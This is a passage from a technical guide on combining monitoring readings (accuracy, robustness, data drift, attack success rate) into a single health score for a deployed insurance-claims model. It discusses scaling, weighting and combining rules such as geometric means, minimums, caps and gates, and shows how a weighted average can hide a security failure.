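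The team can keep the baseline fixed by freezing the average and spread of a reference period, as the OECD handbook suggests. But a score of 50 would still mean "as usual" rather than "acceptable", so standardised readings are much more useful for detecting change than for judging whether the present state is good enough.

### Distance from a target

Some builders divide the reading by a target. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for testing robot control software before deployment, computes a score from 0 to 100 in which the grasp success rate counts for up to 30 points. It divides that rate by 0.92 and caps the result at 1. A fall in the rate from 99% to 92% would therefore leave this part of the score at 30 points. Only a separate component worth 10 points compares the success rate with an earlier baseline.

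The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the development of an AI model, avoids this by using two reference models. A model the developers want to match is set at 0 and a stronger one at 1, and results can fall below 0 or above 1. The report warns that overall scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references. If a team raises its target every year, its score will fall even if the system stays the same.

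Division also makes the score depend on how the team expresses the reading. Suppose the insurer wants its system to resist at least 95% of test attacks, and it resisted 90% in January and 30% in April. Dividing these rates by the target gives scores of 95 and 32. The insurer could also express the target as at most 5% of attacks succeeding. Dividing 5% by the actual success rates of 10% and 70% gives scores of 50 and 7.

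The OECD handbook has a similar example with temperature and humidity in two invented countries. It divides each value by that of the leading country and averages the two results. One country's index rises slightly from 2003 to 2004 when temperatures are in Celsius, but falls slightly when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. Both changes are too small to show in the handbook's figures, which are rounded to three decimals.

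### Pass or fail

The simplest conversion gives a component 100 if it meets a threshold and 0 if it does not. This is easy to explain and suits requirements with no middle ground. ROBOGATE, for example, gives 25 points for a test without collisions and 0 otherwise, so a robot that collides even once can't score above 75.

The drawback is that the score doesn't show how badly a system failed a requirement. Suppose the insurer requires accuracy of at least 90%, robustness of at least 85%, a PSI below 0.10 and an attack success rate of at most 20%. The system passes all four in January and scores 100. In April it fails only on security and scores 80, which is still green. It would score 80 whether 21% of the attacks succeeded or all of them did.

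*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contains a short program that rates whether a system is ready for deployment. The program compares seven readings, including drift, with thresholds and calculates the share that pass, so a system that fails one check scores 0.86. It also reports whether all seven passed and the result of each check. A dashboard that showed only the 0.86 would leave out these results, which are the most useful part of the output.

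### An alarm stuck at its maximum

Solozobov tested a score built from passes and fails on 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. A simple statistical model learned from the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default. Four monitors then compared each later year with 2008 or examined the model's predictions:

- PSI of the model's scores, with a threshold of 0.25 and a weight of 1/6.
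- PSI of the input variables, with a threshold of 0.25 and a weight of 1/3.
- Entropy, a measure of how undecided the predictions are, with a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 1/4.
- Change in confidence, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's confidence in the two periods, with a threshold of 0.15 and a weight of 1/4.

The combined alarm is the sum of the weights of all monitors above their thresholds. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher values are worse, unlike in a health score.

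Solozobov used the original data and three damaged versions of it. The first added random noise to three input variables, including income. The noise grew from 0.3 standard deviations in 2009 to 2.0 from 2013 onwards. The second had the same noise and also reversed the recorded outcomes of 2% to 20% of the loans, so that some borrowers who had repaid counted as defaulters and some defaulters counted as having repaid. The third left the inputs unchanged and reversed 3% to 25% of the outcomes.

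| Year | PSI of scores | PSI of inputs | Entropy | Change in confidence | Alarm, unchanged data | Alarm, damaged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.611 | 0.069 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| 2010 | 0.052 | 1.001 | 0.618 | 0.090 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| 2011 | 0.243 | 1.402 | 0.641 | 0.152 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| 2012 | 0.489 | 1.647 | 0.701 | 0.261 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2013 | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

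The four monitor columns show the unchanged data. Damaging the inputs changed the combined alarm only in 2011, when it rose by 0.167. The PSI of the model's scores was 0.243 that year, just below its threshold, and the noise pushed it over, which added that monitor's weight of 1/6. In 2009 and 2010 the noise did not push any additional monitor over its threshold. From 2012 to 2018 every monitor had already triggered on the unchanged data, so the alarm was at its maximum with or without the damage.

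Reversing up to 25% of the outcomes did not change any of the four monitors in any year, because none of them uses the outcomes. No choice of thresholds could have altered that. But the saturation comes from the conversion, since the underlying readings still responded to the damaged inputs. In 2013, the noise raised the PSI of the scores from 1.029 to 1.211, and across all years it raised the PSI of the inputs by up to 1.839.

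The alarm missed large changes even below its maximum. It stayed at 0.583 between 2009 and 2010 while the PSI of the inputs doubled. A scale with fixed end points can saturate in the same way. The insurer's formula would give a drift score of 0 for every year from 2009, because the PSI of the inputs never fell below 0.5.

Solozobov, who works alone and also wrote the monitoring software, describes the experiment as a stress test, with 2008 kept as the reference throughout and the model never retrained. A lender that updated its model and reference every year would probably see less saturation. The high alarm was justified, because a model from 2008 was badly out of date by 2018, but an alarm already at its maximum can't signal a further problem. An operator also has no undamaged copy of the data for comparison, so in practice even the raw readings would be harder to interpret than in the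 experiment.

### Which formulas survive a change of scale

Measurement theory explains why the verdict on the insurer's system depends so much on the conversion. It sorts scales by the changes that leave their meaning intact, an approach that *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to measures of AI systems. Three types matter here:

- On an ordinal scale only the order has meaning, as with the grades "healthy", "warning" and "error". Any numbers in the right order will do.
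- On an interval scale differences also have meaning, but the zero is arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example.
- On a ratio scale the zero is real and only the unit is arbitrary, as with weight in kilograms or pounds.

According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), an interval scale is enough to justify a mean, while statements such as "twice as much" need a ratio scale. Averaging grades is therefore risky, because they may not be evenly spaced. If healthy is 2, warning is 1 and error is 0, a system with two warnings ties with one that has a healthy status and an error. If healthy is 3 instead, the system with the error has the higher average.

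PSI is on a ratio scale where zero means no change, but its unit depends on the base of the logarithm. A PSI of 0.05 with natural logarithms is 0.072 with logarithms to base 2, so a team that switches software has to check that its end point of 0.25 still applies.

A mean of several variables needs more than a suitable scale for each. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, studied which indices keep their ordering when someone changes the scales of the variables. An index keeps its ordering if, whenever it ranks one situation above another, it still does so after any permitted change. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, summarises the results, of which three are relevant to health scores:

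| Permitted change | Index that keeps its ordering |
|---|---|
| A separate change of unit for each variable, with every zero fixed | Weighted geometric mean |
| The same change of unit for all variables, with a separate shift of each zero | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| A separate change of unit and zero for each variable | Only an index that follows a single variable |

*Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, a newspaper-style summary by Ebert and Welsch (2003) of their work, compares two bodies of water. Water A contains 0.08 milligrams of phosphorus and 0.12 grams of suspended matter per litre, and water B contains 0.14 milligrams and 0.09 grams. Adding the numbers gives 0.20 for A and 0.23 for B, so B looks dirtier. With both substances in milligrams, the sums are 120.08 and 90.14, so A looks dirtier. Multiplying the two values makes B look dirtier with either choice of units.

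The algebra is short. The weighted geometric mean multiplies the component scores $x_i$ after raising each to the power of its weight $w_i$. If a change of unit multiplies each score by its own factor $a_i$, then

$$\prod_i (a_i x_i)^{w_i} = \left(\prod_i a_i^{w_i}\right) \prod_i x_i^{w_i}.$$

The bracket is the same for January and April, so it can't affect which month scores higher. In the arithmetic mean, the same change turns each weight $w_i$ into $w_i a_i$, which can reverse the order. Moving the zero points adds $b_i$ to each score. This adds the constant $\sum_i w_i b_i$ to the arithmetic mean in both months, so the difference between them stays the same. It can reverse the order in the geometric mean, because $(x_i + b_i)^{w_i}$ has no factor common to both months that can be taken out.

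For this reason, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the geometric mean to combine language models' energy use on seven benchmarks. If one benchmark gets twice as many questions, every model's energy use on it doubles and the ranking stays the same. The geometric mean suits energy because energy has a real zero.

The insurer's new accuracy scale changes both the unit and the zero, and so the geometric mean reverses too:

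| Accuracy scale | Arithmetic mean, January | Arithmetic mean, April | Geometric mean, January | Geometric mean, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 89.6 | 81.4 | 89.4 | 74.9 |
| 92% to 98% | 65.3 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 64.8 |

The arithmetic mean reverses only because of the stretch, and the geometric mean reverses only because of subtracting 92, which changes the ratios between readings. A rise from 94 to 96 is a gain of 2%, but after the subtraction it becomes a rise from 2 to 4, which doubles the reading.

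A single score of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so builders sometimes move the zero point to avoid this. Adeleke and colleagues add 50 to each score before multiplying and subtract 50 afterwards. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a measure of how efficiently organisations use AI models, instead raises all values to at least one billionth. The size of such a floor greatly affects the result for any system that reaches it. If the insurer's drift score were 0 in April, with the original accuracy scale, the geometric mean would be about 30 with a floor of 1 point and about 1 with a floor of one billionth of the scale.

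Since the builder can choose both end points for every component, component scores fall under the last row of Ebert and Welsch's results. No formula that uses all four components keeps the same ordering under every choice of end points. Counting how many components got better or worse can produce circular rankings, so it doesn't solve the problem. In Welsch's example with three pollutants, the second year is worse than the first on two of them, and the third year is worse than the second on two, yet the third year is better than the first on two.

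### Choosing the end points

The builder therefore needs a reason from outside the formula to treat a point on one component as comparable to a point on another. Sometimes the reason is scientific. In Welsch's example of over-fertilised water, a tonne of phosphorus has about the same effect as ten tonnes of nitrogen, so the two can go into one sum. The insurer could use money as the common scale if it knew what each failure cost. It can estimate the cost of wrongly paid claims, but the cost of a weakness to attack depends on how many fraudsters find it.

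A more practical rule is to base the end points on what the organisation would do, so that a 0 means the same thing for every component. A component should score 0 at the reading where the organisation would take the system out of use, and 100 at the reading beyond which it would see no point in further improvement.

Suppose the insurer would stop automatic payments if accuracy fell to 80% or if half of the test attacks succeeded. The accuracy scale then runs from 80% to 100%, and accuracy scores 70 in January and 80 in April. The security scale runs from a 50% attack success rate down to 0%, and security scores 80 in January and 0 in April. If the existing scales for robustness and drift already meet the rule, the health score falls from 78 to 69. The insurer would have to set the green threshold again, because 80 was chosen for the old scale. By the same rule, an accuracy scale of 92% to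 98% would be right only if the insurer would stop automatic payments at 92%.

These levels are still judgements, and two sensible managers may choose differently. But managers understand and can debate when to stop automatic payments, whereas few would have an opinion on the slope of a conversion formula. The team should record the levels before it sees the results. If it changes the levels later, it should recalculate the earlier scores.

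Each component score should appear with its raw reading, because every conversion loses information. A security score of 0 could mean that 50% of attacks succeed or that all of them do, whereas "0 (70% of test attacks succeed)" gives the rate. An engineer can see from "0 (PSI 1.89, last year 1.65)" that the data are still drifting, which the drift score alone can't show.

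## Setting the weights

The insurer gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and each of the other components 0.2. In a weighted average, the weights determine only how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, so these values do not mean that accuracy is twice as important as security.

### Weights as exchange rates

One extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.4 points to the insurer's health score, and two more successful attacks in every 100 take 0.4 points off. The weights therefore commit the insurer to treating one point of accuracy as worth two points of attack success. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove this for weighted averages in general. If component $j$ falls by one point, the number of points that component $r$ has to gain to keep the health score $H$ unchanged is

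$$\frac{\partial H / \partial x_j}{\partial H / \partial x_r} = \frac{w_j}{w_r}.$$

The ratio doesn't depend on the current scores. The insurer's formula charges the same for a rise in attack success from 10% to 12% as for one from 68% to 70%.

To turn this into an exchange rate between readings, the builder also needs the end points of each scale. With the insurer's current end points, a rise of 0.01 in PSI lowers the insurer's score by 0.8 points, as much as a fall of two percentage points in accuracy. Few managers would accept 200 more wrong decisions in every 10,000 to avoid such a small change in the mix of claims. If the insurer instead bases the end points on when it would stop automatic payments, the same weights make one percentage point of accuracy worth five percentage points of attack success instead of two.

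For this reason nobody can find the right weights by asking how important security is in general. As Munda and Nardo point out, importance belongs to the component itself and stays the same whatever scale the builder chooses, while the weights have to change with the scale. The only method they consider free of ambiguity is to ask about trade-offs. A manager compares two imaginary versions of the system that differ in just two components, and adjusts one reading until neither version seems better. Four components take three such comparisons. Suppose the manager would give up one point of accuracy for any of the following:

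- two fewer successful attacks per 100
- two more points of robustness
- a PSI that is lower by 0.005

Each of these is worth two points on its component's scale, so accuracy needs twice the weight of any other component. Since the weights add up to 1, they must be 0.4 for accuracy and 0.2 each for robustness, drift and security.

Munda and Nardo admit that setting weights by trade-offs is much harder than rating importance, and that it assumes exact readings. It can also show that no fixed weights fit a person's preferences. For example, a manager might trade one point of accuracy for two points of attack success when attack success is at 10%, but not when it is at 60%. A weighted average can't represent that view because it uses a constant exchange rate.

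### Weight and influence

A component's influence is how much of the health score's actual movement it accounts for. If the component scores vary independently, the variance of the health score (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the terms $w_i^2\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of component $i$. The influence of component $i$ is its share of that sum:

$$\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}.$$

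Suppose the insurer's monthly component scores have had standard deviations of 1, 2, 10 and 5 points.

| Component | Weight | Standard deviation | $w^2\sigma^2$ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 1 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Robustness | 20% | 2 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Drift | 20% | 10 | 4.00 | 75% |
| Security | 20% | 5 | 1.00 | 19% |

Accuracy has the largest weight but almost no influence on the score's monthly changes, which mostly reflect shifts in the mix of claim types, including the harmless rise in travel claims every summer.

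The insurer could make the influences 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% by giving accuracy a weight of about 64% and security only 9%. The April failure would then lower the April score by 5.4 points instead of 12, leaving it at a comfortable 89.5. Influence describes how the score has moved in the past, whereas the weight determines how far it will fall when a component fails. It is therefore better to set the weights as exchange rates and publish the influences next to them, which is one of the options Paruolo and colleagues recommend.

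They illustrate the gap between weight and influence with a university dean who rates staff by an equally weighted average of three scores, for publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the average and the others for 11% each. (The preprint has 1.6% for the others, but the shares of uncorrelated scores must add up to 100%.) The dean can correct this by standardising the scores. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each then has an influence of 0.66 and publications only 0.23. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

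The simple formula doesn't work for correlated components, so Paruolo and colleagues use the correlation ratio:

$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[H \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}.$$

An analyst plots the overall score against component $i$, fits a curve, and divides the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the score. This ratio is the average proportion by which the score's variance would shrink if the component were held fixed. When the curve is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the component and the score. The ratios of correlated components can add up to more than 1, because each includes variation that the component shares with the others.

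In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students and citations per staff member both had a weight of 0.20, but their influences were about 0.20 and 0.41. Unequal weights can also produce nearly equal influence. The four indicators of the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 0.11 to 0.33, but their influences were all between 0.77 and 0.84, because countries that did well on one indicator mostly did well on the others.

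### Components that move together

Paruolo and colleagues also looked for weights that would give each indicator the importance the index's developers had stated. If the relationships are linear, exactly one set of weights adding up to 1 does this. In four of the five indices they tested, that set included a negative weight, so no set of positive weights could have given each indicator its stated importance.

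A health score can easily have the same problem, because accuracy and robustness overlap. A better model usually handles clean and altered documents better. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with drift or security. Even if the insurer gave robustness a weight of 0, it would still have 64% (0.8²) as much influence as accuracy, because the two scores move together. Any positive weight would raise that percentage. The insurer could make accuracy twice as influential as robustness only by giving robustness a negative weight, and then an improvement in robustness alone would lower the health score.

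Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, found that a component's weight can differ from its influence on the overall score. They studied the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. Its developers considered reporting practices twice as important as each of the other three components, so they gave it a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. When the influences were scaled to add up to 1, however, reporting practices had an influence of 0.303 and safeguards, one of the other three, had 0.276. For these influences to be 0.4 and 0.2, the two components' weights would have to be 1.30 and −0.46. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices.

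An analyst can also separate a component's own influence on the index from the influence it shares with the other components. The analyst predicts the component from the others, then measures how much of the index's variation the unpredicted part explains. If that part explains almost nothing, changing the component's weight may hardly change the scores.

An insurer that got this result for robustness would be wrong to drop it, because the component is there to catch a month in which robustness falls and accuracy doesn't, and past correlations are a poor guide to such a month. A better response is to agree on a joint weight for the two components and then divide it between them. The correlations are also uncertain when a score is new. With 12 monthly readings, two unrelated components will show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about one time in ten.

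Negatively correlated components cancel each other out. The Good Country Index rates what countries contribute to the rest of the world, using seven equally weighted components. Becker and colleagues found that one of them, international peace and security, had less than 2% of the total influence because it tended to fall when the others rose. The insurer's robustness reading could behave similarly, because a drop in clean accuracy can raise it.

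### Equal, expert and statistical weights

Equal weights are the easiest choice. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world, gives each of its four scores a weight of 0.25. It defends this as a neutral default and acknowledges that the weights are not empirically calibrated. But equal weights also set exchange rates between the measures. One point of accuracy would count as much as one point of attack success, and the insurer's April score would be 77.8, which is no longer green.

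The effect of equal weights also depends on how the builder divides the subject. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* gives 166 indicators the same weight, and because 57 of them concern the environment, it gets 34% of the total weight. If the insurer listed accuracy separately for motor, home, travel and pet claims, accuracy would have four of seven equal weights, and security's share would drop from 25% to 14%.

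The choice of weights sometimes hardly matters. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which rates language models for financial work, uses equal weights for its headline scores because no plausible weights would reverse the large gap between the frontier models and an open-weights baseline. The insurer's comparison is harder because three components improved between January and April while one collapsed.

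Many builders ask experts instead. In budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 tokens among the components. In pairwise comparison, experts judge two components at a time, which takes 6 comparisons for four components and 21 for seven. A consistency check then identifies experts who contradict themselves. In both methods, experts usually judge importance in general, so their answers are hard to use as exchange rates unless the experts know what 0 and 100 mean on each scale.

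Weights that suit one purpose can also be wrong for another. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines ten scores into a trust score for AI agents. Instruction integrity (whether the agent still follows the user's original request) gets a weight of 0.15, because a failure there invalidates every later step. Security gets 0.08. This is reasonable for judging a sequence of steps, but it means that a fall in security from 100 to 0 lowers the trust score by only 8 points. Nag and colleagues say the weights still need empirical calibration, and they don't rely on the weights alone, because they apply a separate cap to critical failures.

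Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. The most common, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the standardised components that varies the most. With the correlations assumed above, it would split the weight equally between accuracy and robustness and give none to drift and security. The OECD handbook lists as a weakness that the method minimises the contribution of indicators that don't move with the others. This is a serious flaw for a health score, which should reveal a security failure even when it occurs on its own.

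*The Token Efficiency Index* uses "benefit of the doubt" weighting, on the grounds that there is no principled basis for fixed weights. This method gives each organisation the weights that favour it most, as long as no organisation scores above 1 with those weights. If the insurer treated its two months as separate organisations, both would score a perfect 1, April with all its weight on accuracy and January with all its weight on security.

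da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, compared 17 methods on data for ten invented countries. Most gave similar rankings. The differences arose mainly with methods that derive weights from the data and for countries with unbalanced profiles, and the insurer's April scores (96, 95, 90 and 30) are as unbalanced as that.

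### Sampling many sets of weights

Steinle (2025) notes in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* that even experts find it very hard to state precise preferences. The method, preference sampling, therefore draws thousands of sets of weights at random. For each set, it computes every model's weighted average and records the winner. A model's trustworthiness score is the share of draws it wins. The user can tilt the draws towards some components and narrow or widen their spread to express more or less confidence.

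Steinle applied the method to published test results for older language models. In one collection covering eight models, GPT-4 won 81.2% of the draws when they favoured robustness, and Llama 2 won 91.5% when they favoured privacy. A single average would have hidden how much the best choice of model depends on the user's priorities.

For the insurer, if every set of weights is equally likely, January beats April in

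$$\frac{1}{\left(1+\frac{2}{60}\right)\left(1+\frac{5}{60}\right)\left(1+\frac{10}{60}\right)} = 77\%$$

of draws, where 2, 5 and 10 are the points gained on accuracy, robustness and drift, and 60 is the loss on security. So most ways of weighting the components favour January, but nearly a quarter favour April.

The scores only compare candidates with one another. January's 77% doesn't show that the system was sound in January, and adding a third month could change it. A candidate that does well overall may also score zero. In Steinle's other collection, of 21 models, the one with the second-highest average (75.1%) scored 0.0% because some other model always beat it. Preference sampling is therefore more useful for choosing between versions of a system than for monitoring one.

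### Weights from expected loss

An organisation that knows how much money its failures cost can use those costs to set the exchange rates. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month and a wrong decision costs 200 euros on average. Fraudsters make 50 attacks a month, and each successful attack costs 5,000 euros.

| | January | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 600 | 400 | −200 |
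| Cost of wrong decisions | €120,000 | €80,000 | −€40,000 |
| Successful attacks | 5 | 35 | +30 |
| Cost of successful attacks | €25,000 | €175,000 | +€150,000 |
| Expected loss | €145,000 | €255,000 | +€110,000 |

The accuracy gain saves 40,000 euros and the extra attacks cost 150,000, so the expected loss rises by 76%.

On these figures, a point of accuracy is worth 20,000 euros and a point of attack success 2,500, a ratio of eight to one. The insurer's weights imply a ratio of two to one, which would be right only with 200 attacks a month. The insurer had given security more weight relative to accuracy than its cost justified, and the score still stayed green. Better weights would not have helped, since a health score made up of just these two components, weighted by cost, would have fallen by only 4.9 points. The fall is that small because the scale runs down to a system that gets every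 claim wrong and stops no attacks. The total in euros makes the deterioration much easier to see.

The components can be added once they are converted to losses in euros, because a euro saved on wrong decisions offsets a euro lost to fraud. This holds only if the cost grows in proportion to the number of failures, which is doubtful if 35 thefts in a month would bring in the regulator and 5 would not. The insurer also has to avoid counting a loss twice, since a successful attack is a wrong decision and may already be part of the audited error rate. Some harms don't offset each other. For example, money the insurer saves does not compensate a customer whose valid claim it refused.

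The table has no rows for robustness and drift because audited accuracy already includes errors on the blurred documents customers actually send, and drift loses the insurer no money until it leads to wrong decisions. Giving either a separate cost would count the same mistakes twice, unless that cost covered future losses that accuracy doesn't yet reflect. An insurer that uses expected loss can leave both out of the sum and monitor them as early warnings.

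The least certain figure is the number of attacks. Each attempted attack costs 3,000 euros more in April than in January (60% of 5,000), so about 13 attacks a month cancel out the 40,000 euros saved. With fewer attacks the result reverses, and an insurer that had noticed ten a month would conclude that its system had improved.

That count could easily be wrong, since the insurer knows only about attacks it has detected, and successful ones are the hardest to detect. The number also depends on the success rate. Once fraudsters learn that seven in ten attempts work, they will make more of them, and at 500 a month the extra cost would be 1.5 million euros. Errors on ordinary claims don't attract more claims, so the volume of claims is much easier to predict from one month to the next than the number of attacks. The insurer should calculate the loss for a range of attack frequencies and report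 the break-even point. If credible estimates lie on both sides of 13, the insurer can't tell from expected loss whether the system got better or worse.

### Who should set the weights

The insurer's claims managers know what a wrong decision costs, and its fraud investigators have the best idea of how often people attack the system. The engineers who run the system can supply the readings, but they shouldn't set the weights alone if the score is also used to judge their work. These groups may well disagree. *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warns that stakeholders may disagree about weighting and that no single solution fits every case. A senior manager who answers for losses from both wrong decisions and attacks can make the final decision.

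The team needs to choose the weights before it sees the results, as with the end points, because small changes in the weights can change the colour. In April, moving three percentage points of weight from accuracy to security lowers the health score from 81.4 to 79.4, which is no longer green. Nobody could show that a security weight of 0.20 is right and 0.23 is wrong, so a team that chose after seeing the April readings could justify either colour.

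In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) proposes that providers of systems under the EU AI Act declare and justify their weights in the technical documentation for the assessment before sale. Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the context and the designer, but later monitoring records would have to show that the provider still uses the same rule. A company can do the same for a score it uses only internally. It can record each weight as an exchange rate, such as "one point of accuracy for two points of attack success", with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. If it later changes a weight, it should recalculate the earlier scores.

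## Choosing a combining rule that does not hide a failure

Better weights can reduce masking in a health score, but no weighted average can rule it out. Lonkar (2026) proves this in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements.

### Why a weighted average can always mask a failure

Suppose a critical component has weight $w$ and the other components share the remaining $1 - w$. System X scores 0 on the critical component and 100 on all the others, so its health score is $100(1-w)$. System Y scores $b$ on every component, so its health score is also $b$, because the weights add up to 1. Whenever

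$$0 < b < 100(1-w),$$

X gets the higher health score, although it fails completely on the critical component and Y does not.

The insurer gives security a weight of 0.2, so a system that stops no attacks but is otherwise perfect scores 80, which is still green, while a system that scores 79 on all four components is not green.

In a weighted average, total failure of a component with weight $w$ lowers the score by at most $100w$ points. If green starts at $T$, that failure can take an otherwise perfect system out of green only if $w$ is greater than $1 - T/100$. Four equal weights of 0.25 meet this condition when green starts at 80, because the score drops to 75. But if 70% of attacks succeed, an otherwise perfect system still scores 82.5 and stays green. More components make the problem worse. With ten, every weight can meet the condition only if green starts above 90.

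Lonkar does not dismiss composite scores, which may be used to rank systems that already meet each critical requirement but should not be used to decide whether they meet them.

### From the average to the minimum

Other formulas give low component scores more effect. The most common ones belong to a single family, the power means:

$$M_p = \left(\sum_i w_i\, x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $x_i$ are the component scores and the builder chooses $p$. The lower $p$ is, the more a bad score pulls the result down.

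| Rule | $p$ | Formula | January | April | Highest attack success rate at which an otherwise perfect system stays green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1 | $\sum w_i x_i$ | 89.6 | 81.4 | 100% |
| Geometric mean | 0 (limit) | $\prod x_i^{w_i}$ | 89.4 | 74.9 | 67% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | $1 / \sum (w_i/x_i)$ | 89.3 | 66.0 | 55% |
| Power mean with $p=-5$ | −5 | as above | 88.6 | 41.3 | 38% |
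| Minimum | −∞ (limit) | $\min x_i$ | 80 | 30 | 20% |

The harmonic mean for April is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{0.4}{96} + \frac{0.2}{95} + \frac{0.2}{90} + \frac{0.2}{30}} = 66.0.$$

Security has a fifth of the weight but makes up 44% of the sum in the denominator, because its weight is divided by a low score. As $p$ falls further, the term for the lowest score $m$ outgrows all the others, and the formula approaches $m\,w^{1/p}$, where $w$ is that score's weight. For April with $p = -5$ this is $30 \times 0.2^{-1/5} = 41.4$, very close to the exact value. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, $w^{1/p}$ approaches 1, so the result approaches $m$ regardless of the weights.

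Four of the five rules, all but the minimum, give nearly the same result in January, when the component scores are close together. *The Token Efficiency Index* suggests using the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means as a signal, since a large gap shows that a good average depends on strong components compensating for a weak one. For the insurer, this gap grows from 0.2 points in January to 6.5 in April, so it could serve as an easily computed warning alongside the existing score.

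A lower $p$ also changes the exchange rates between components. If component $j$ falls by one point, component $r$ has to gain about

$$\frac{w_j}{w_r}\left(\frac{x_r}{x_j}\right)^{1-p}$$

points to make up for it. In the weighted average the bracket has no effect, so one point of security is always worth half a point of accuracy. In the geometric mean it is worth 0.52 points of accuracy in January but 1.6 in April, and in the harmonic mean 0.55 and 5.1. These means can therefore represent a manager whose exchange rate changes as more attacks succeed.

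The OECD handbook shows the effect with two invented countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the uneven country raises one of its low scores from 1 to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19%, while an extra point on any indicator raises the other country's by only 4%. So the geometric mean gives an organisation a stronger reason to repair its weakest area. In April, one more point of security would add 0.50 to the insurer's geometric mean, and one more point of accuracy would add 0.31. In the weighted average, a point of accuracy would add twice as much as a point of security.

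Even so, the geometric and harmonic means reduce masking but don't eliminate it. Under the geometric mean, an otherwise perfect system stays green when two thirds of attacks succeed. Neither mean corrects for overlap between components. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for systems of AI agents, uses a weighted geometric mean to combine evidence about how confident the system can be, and notes that two components derived from the same evidence still count it twice. The minimum avoids this double counting because adding an exact copy of a component doesn't change the lowest score.

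### Ranking methods without compensation

Munda and Nardo argue that builders who want weights to express importance need a rule that allows no compensation. They recommend methods that follow Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French voting theorist. The builder compares two systems on each component and gives that component's weight to the better system. The system with the larger total ranks higher. Only the systems' order on each component matters, so the builder doesn't have to convert the readings to a common scale.

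The insurer can treat January and April as two candidates. April is better on accuracy, robustness and drift, which together have a weight of 0.8, and January is better only on security. April therefore ranks above January, and would even if every attack succeeded. In this method, a large gain on one component can't offset a loss on another, but a large loss also counts no more than a small one. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that preventing such offsets means losing information about the size of differences. Giving security more than half of the weight would reverse the result, but security alone would then decide every comparison. The ranking can also become circular, as in Welsch's comparison of three years of pollution.

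The choice of rule can change a ranking considerably. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on an index of technological achievement, using equal weights under every rule. South Korea comes 5th with the weighted average, 9th with the Condorcet method and 16th with the geometric mean. It had many patents, but its figures for royalties and the internet were far below those of the other leading countries.

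### Caps and gates

A cap limits the health score once a critical component falls below a set level, a device that some hospital ratings also use. A gate never lets the health score exceed the lowest critical component. The formula for a gate is

$$H_{\text{gate}} = \min\left(\min_{i \in C} x_i,\; \sum_i w_i x_i\right),$$

where $C$ is the set of critical components. If the insurer makes accuracy and security critical, the January score is the lowest of 94, 90 and 89.6, which is 89.6. The April score is the lowest of 96, 30 and 81.4, which is 30. The plain minimum gives 80 for January because of the drift score, whereas the gate ignores drift except as part of the average.

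AgentAudit, by Nag and colleagues, gives security a low weight of 0.08 but caps the total score at 30 if security scores 29.9 or less. The same rule applies to tool faithfulness (whether the agent reports its tools' results correctly) and execution integrity (whether it works in the expected way).

Applied to the insurer's April scores, this cap produces a cliff:

| Security score | Weighted average | With AgentAudit's cap | With the gate |
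|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 31 |
| 30 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 30 |
| 29 | 81.2 | 30 | 29 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 30 | 10 |
| 0 | 75.4 | 30 | 0 |

With 70 successful attacks in 100, the system is green. One more takes 51.4 points off the score, and a further 29 do not change it. Any pass mark creates a jump, but this one is badly placed because the insurer has no reason to treat 70 and 71 successful attacks so differently. Like the end points of a scale, the cap's trigger level should be one at which the organisation would act. The gate has no such jump and needs no trigger level, but someone still has to decide which components are critical.

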